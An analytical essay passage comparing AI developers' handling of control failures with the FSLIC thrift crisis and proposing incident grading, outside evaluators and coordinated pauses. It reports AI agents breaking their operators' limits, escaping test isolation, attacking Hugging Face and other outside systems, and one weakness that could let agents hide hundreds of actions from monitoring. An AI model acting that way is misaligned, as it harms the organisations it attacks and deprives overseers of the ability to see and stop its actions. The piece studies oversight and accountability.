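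The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the pattern. OpenAI gave up a planned release because its own tests had gone badly, and it set no public deadline for reviving it, though rivals could use the time to catch up. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the additional revenue from a better version. A company whose only flagship product had failed the same tests would face a much harder choice.

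The cases therefore fit two explanations. AI companies may be willing to do whatever a failure requires, or they may be willing only when this does little harm to their business. To tell these apart, we would need a case where responding properly to a failure was likely to make a company lose its lead. If the company promptly admitted the failure and stopped for months, that would be strong evidence against the second explanation. Internal records could also help. If companies took longer to disclose incidents that required expensive responses than equally complicated incidents that didn't, the expense would be a likely reason.

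### How the diagnosis sets the bill

A company can admit that something went wrong and still disagree about what it was. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents during tests that the Israeli security firm Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said his firm had set up the tests' isolation incorrectly, that the models had not defeated any safeguards, and that it had fixed the problem the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

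If Lahav is right, the appropriate response was to correct the setup and check other tests for the same mistake. If the main problem is that models attack real systems whenever they get the chance, developers may have to change how they train them, which could take months. Both diagnoses can be true, since a misconfigured test gives a model the opportunity to attack and its training affects how it responds. But a company that is short of time has a reason to prefer Lahav's.

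The definition of a failure has a similar effect. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An intrusion that a firm ends within a day may not meet that definition, even though the agent broke its operator's limits. The attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, comes closer to meeting it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called that attack a significant loss of control and pointed out that the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

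### Preparing the response in advance

The suspension of Fable 5 cut off more users than the government's order required. Anthropic could not verify nationality, so it could not keep the model available to Americans, and every user lost access for almost three weeks. A company can make a future response less disruptive by building capabilities such as nationality verification before it needs them.

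Anthropic did have some capacity to respond. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the suspension, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. A continuing drawback is that the classifier blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock.

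Other preparations would cost little. If OpenAI and the Australian government had agreed beforehand on whom to contact, the Medicare warning would probably not have waited in a public inbox. A company could also leave time in its release schedule for a pause, practice shutting down its agents, and keep an older model ready to replace a withdrawn one. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described new internal measures for rogue agents to an Australian parliamentary committee in October.

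These preparations make short responses feasible but help much less with long ones. Credit lines let the FDIC keep closing banks because it needed money and the Treasury could lend it. An AI company that has to stop for six months needs its rivals to stop too, or investors and customers willing to let it fall behind. A cash reserve would pay its staff during the pause but would not restore its lead.

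More capacity to withdraw models could also encourage risk, because a company that knows it can withdraw a model overnight may release it with weaker safeguards. Any form of insurance has this problem. A company could limit it by choosing its safeguards before it counts on being able to withdraw the model.

### Recognition by people who do not pay

Outsiders have less reason to overlook a damaging failure, but their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the attack, but only the events of July 7 to 13. That period covered the attack and the days leading up to it, but not the June 27 alert, when OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Outsiders could therefore judge the agents' behavior more easily than they could judge how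 the company missed the warning. OpenAI did describe the June 27 decision in its own report.

The Irregular case shows that some evaluators are independent only in name. Irregular ran the tests in which the models escaped, so if it found that the tests were badly set up, it would be faulting its own work. It therefore deserves credit for admitting error, although it has published few technical details. Evaluators would be freer to report failures if a common fund paid them or a regulator chose them, because a developer could not then replace one for reporting too much.

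People who do not bear the losses may also respond too strongly. Anthropic tested the behavior in the Amazon report and found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same things. If that is right, the government took a new product off the market for almost three weeks over a technique that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that Commerce Department researchers who had tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

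A government might order too many suspensions if it loses nothing from them, and a company might accept too few if it loses a great deal. One remedy is to have independent people decide whether a failure has occurred, and to let someone who has to weigh the losses from a suspension choose the response. If the finding is public, the company or regulator has to explain its response.

### Smaller steps instead of one large one

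Under Anthropic's old policy, a single finding could lead to a halt in training. A series of smaller responses makes each finding easier to admit. In June, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get around a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on four factors: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Developers would respond most urgently to the highest scores. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

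A technique that gives an attacker nothing new would score low on the first question, even if everyone could find it online. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' technique was of this kind. If there had been an agreed scale, the government might have asked for a better classifier and left the model available while Anthropic built it.

The proposed scale covers people misusing a model, and a scale for agents would need different criteria. These might include whether the agent reached outside systems, how long it acted before anyone noticed, whether it hid its activity, and whether staff could stop it. The responses could range from isolating one test to stopping a whole type of training to pausing everything. On June 27, OpenAI's staff could perhaps have cut the agents' connections while investigating, without having to decide that the evaluation had failed.

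Grading also shares a weakness with FSLIC's capital rules, because whoever assigns the grade can choose the one just below the level at which the response becomes expensive. Four levels give a company three boundaries at which to do this, although the cost rises less at each than it would at a single boundary. Adding milder responses also doesn't make the most severe one credible if the company expects never to carry it out. The grades would be more reliable if outsiders assigned them, or at least checked them afterward.

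### Pausing together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate how fast they advance, and support cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Neither promised to pause whenever a rival did.

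A shared pause, unlike money, would let a company spend months fixing a failure without losing ground to competitors. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when it discovers a failure that will take six months to fix. If A stops alone, it ends up three months behind, but if both stop, it keeps its lead. Both companies still lose revenue during the pause, but A no longer has to hide the failure to stay ahead.

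B would give up the chance to overtake A. It might agree if it thinks it is equally likely to need the same help later, so that each company in effect insures the other. If A fails much more often, the arrangement becomes unfair, and B would object much as healthy thrifts objected to paying for failed ones. A could also become careless if it knew its rivals would stop whenever it made a mistake. A company that was falling behind might exaggerate a failure in order to slow everyone else down.

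The companies may have a better reason to stop together when they share a weakness. Four of them disclosed incidents in tests that one firm set up, so pausing that kind of testing together would have made each company safer without changing who was ahead. Joint action on a narrow, shared problem also seems more likely than a halt to all training.

Even so, some rivals would probably stay out of the agreement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Companies in countries outside the agreement could keep going. Those inside it would want proof that the others had stopped, and evaluators working within each company could provide some of it. A law that applied to every developer would be more binding than a promise. Anthropic argued in June for strong regulation that applied equally to all developers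 of advanced models.

### The lack of a measure like net worth

FSLIC's officials could argue about which measure of net worth to use, but each one gave a shortfall in dollars that they could compare with the fund. AI companies have no agreed number for how badly control has failed or how much a proper response would cost. This is a serious objection to comparing them with an insurer, because without some idea of what a fix would cost, no one can say that a company is hiding a failure it cannot afford to fix.

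The available counts do not provide that number, and they measure different things. California's attorney general refers to at least 80 incidents. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and Axios reported tens of thousands of episodes under investigation. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so a rising count may reflect better monitoring. One escape that nobody could stop would also matter more than thousands that staff ended within minutes.

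Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. Examiners could still look up the loans of an insolvent thrift with bad records. An agent that avoids monitoring may leave little to examine, and the staff may sincerely believe nothing happened. One weakness METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A low incident count would then be weak evidence that the company had control.

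Companies could publish some partial measures: how long agents acted outside their limits before anyone noticed, what share of staged escape attempts their monitors caught, and how many days they took to tell affected people about an incident after discovering it. Outsiders could check the last figure against records, as they did for the Medicare breach. A company could also estimate how many weeks it would need to retrain or replace each of its main models, and compare that with how long a pause it could afford. This estimate would be the closest equivalent to FSLIC's estimate of what its closures would cost.

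These numbers would be easy to manipulate at first. A company could stage easy escape attempts, or record a discovery only after finishing its investigation, as FSLIC recorded a loss only when it accepted responsibility for a thrift. The 1991 closure rules had a similar weakness because they relied on recorded capital.
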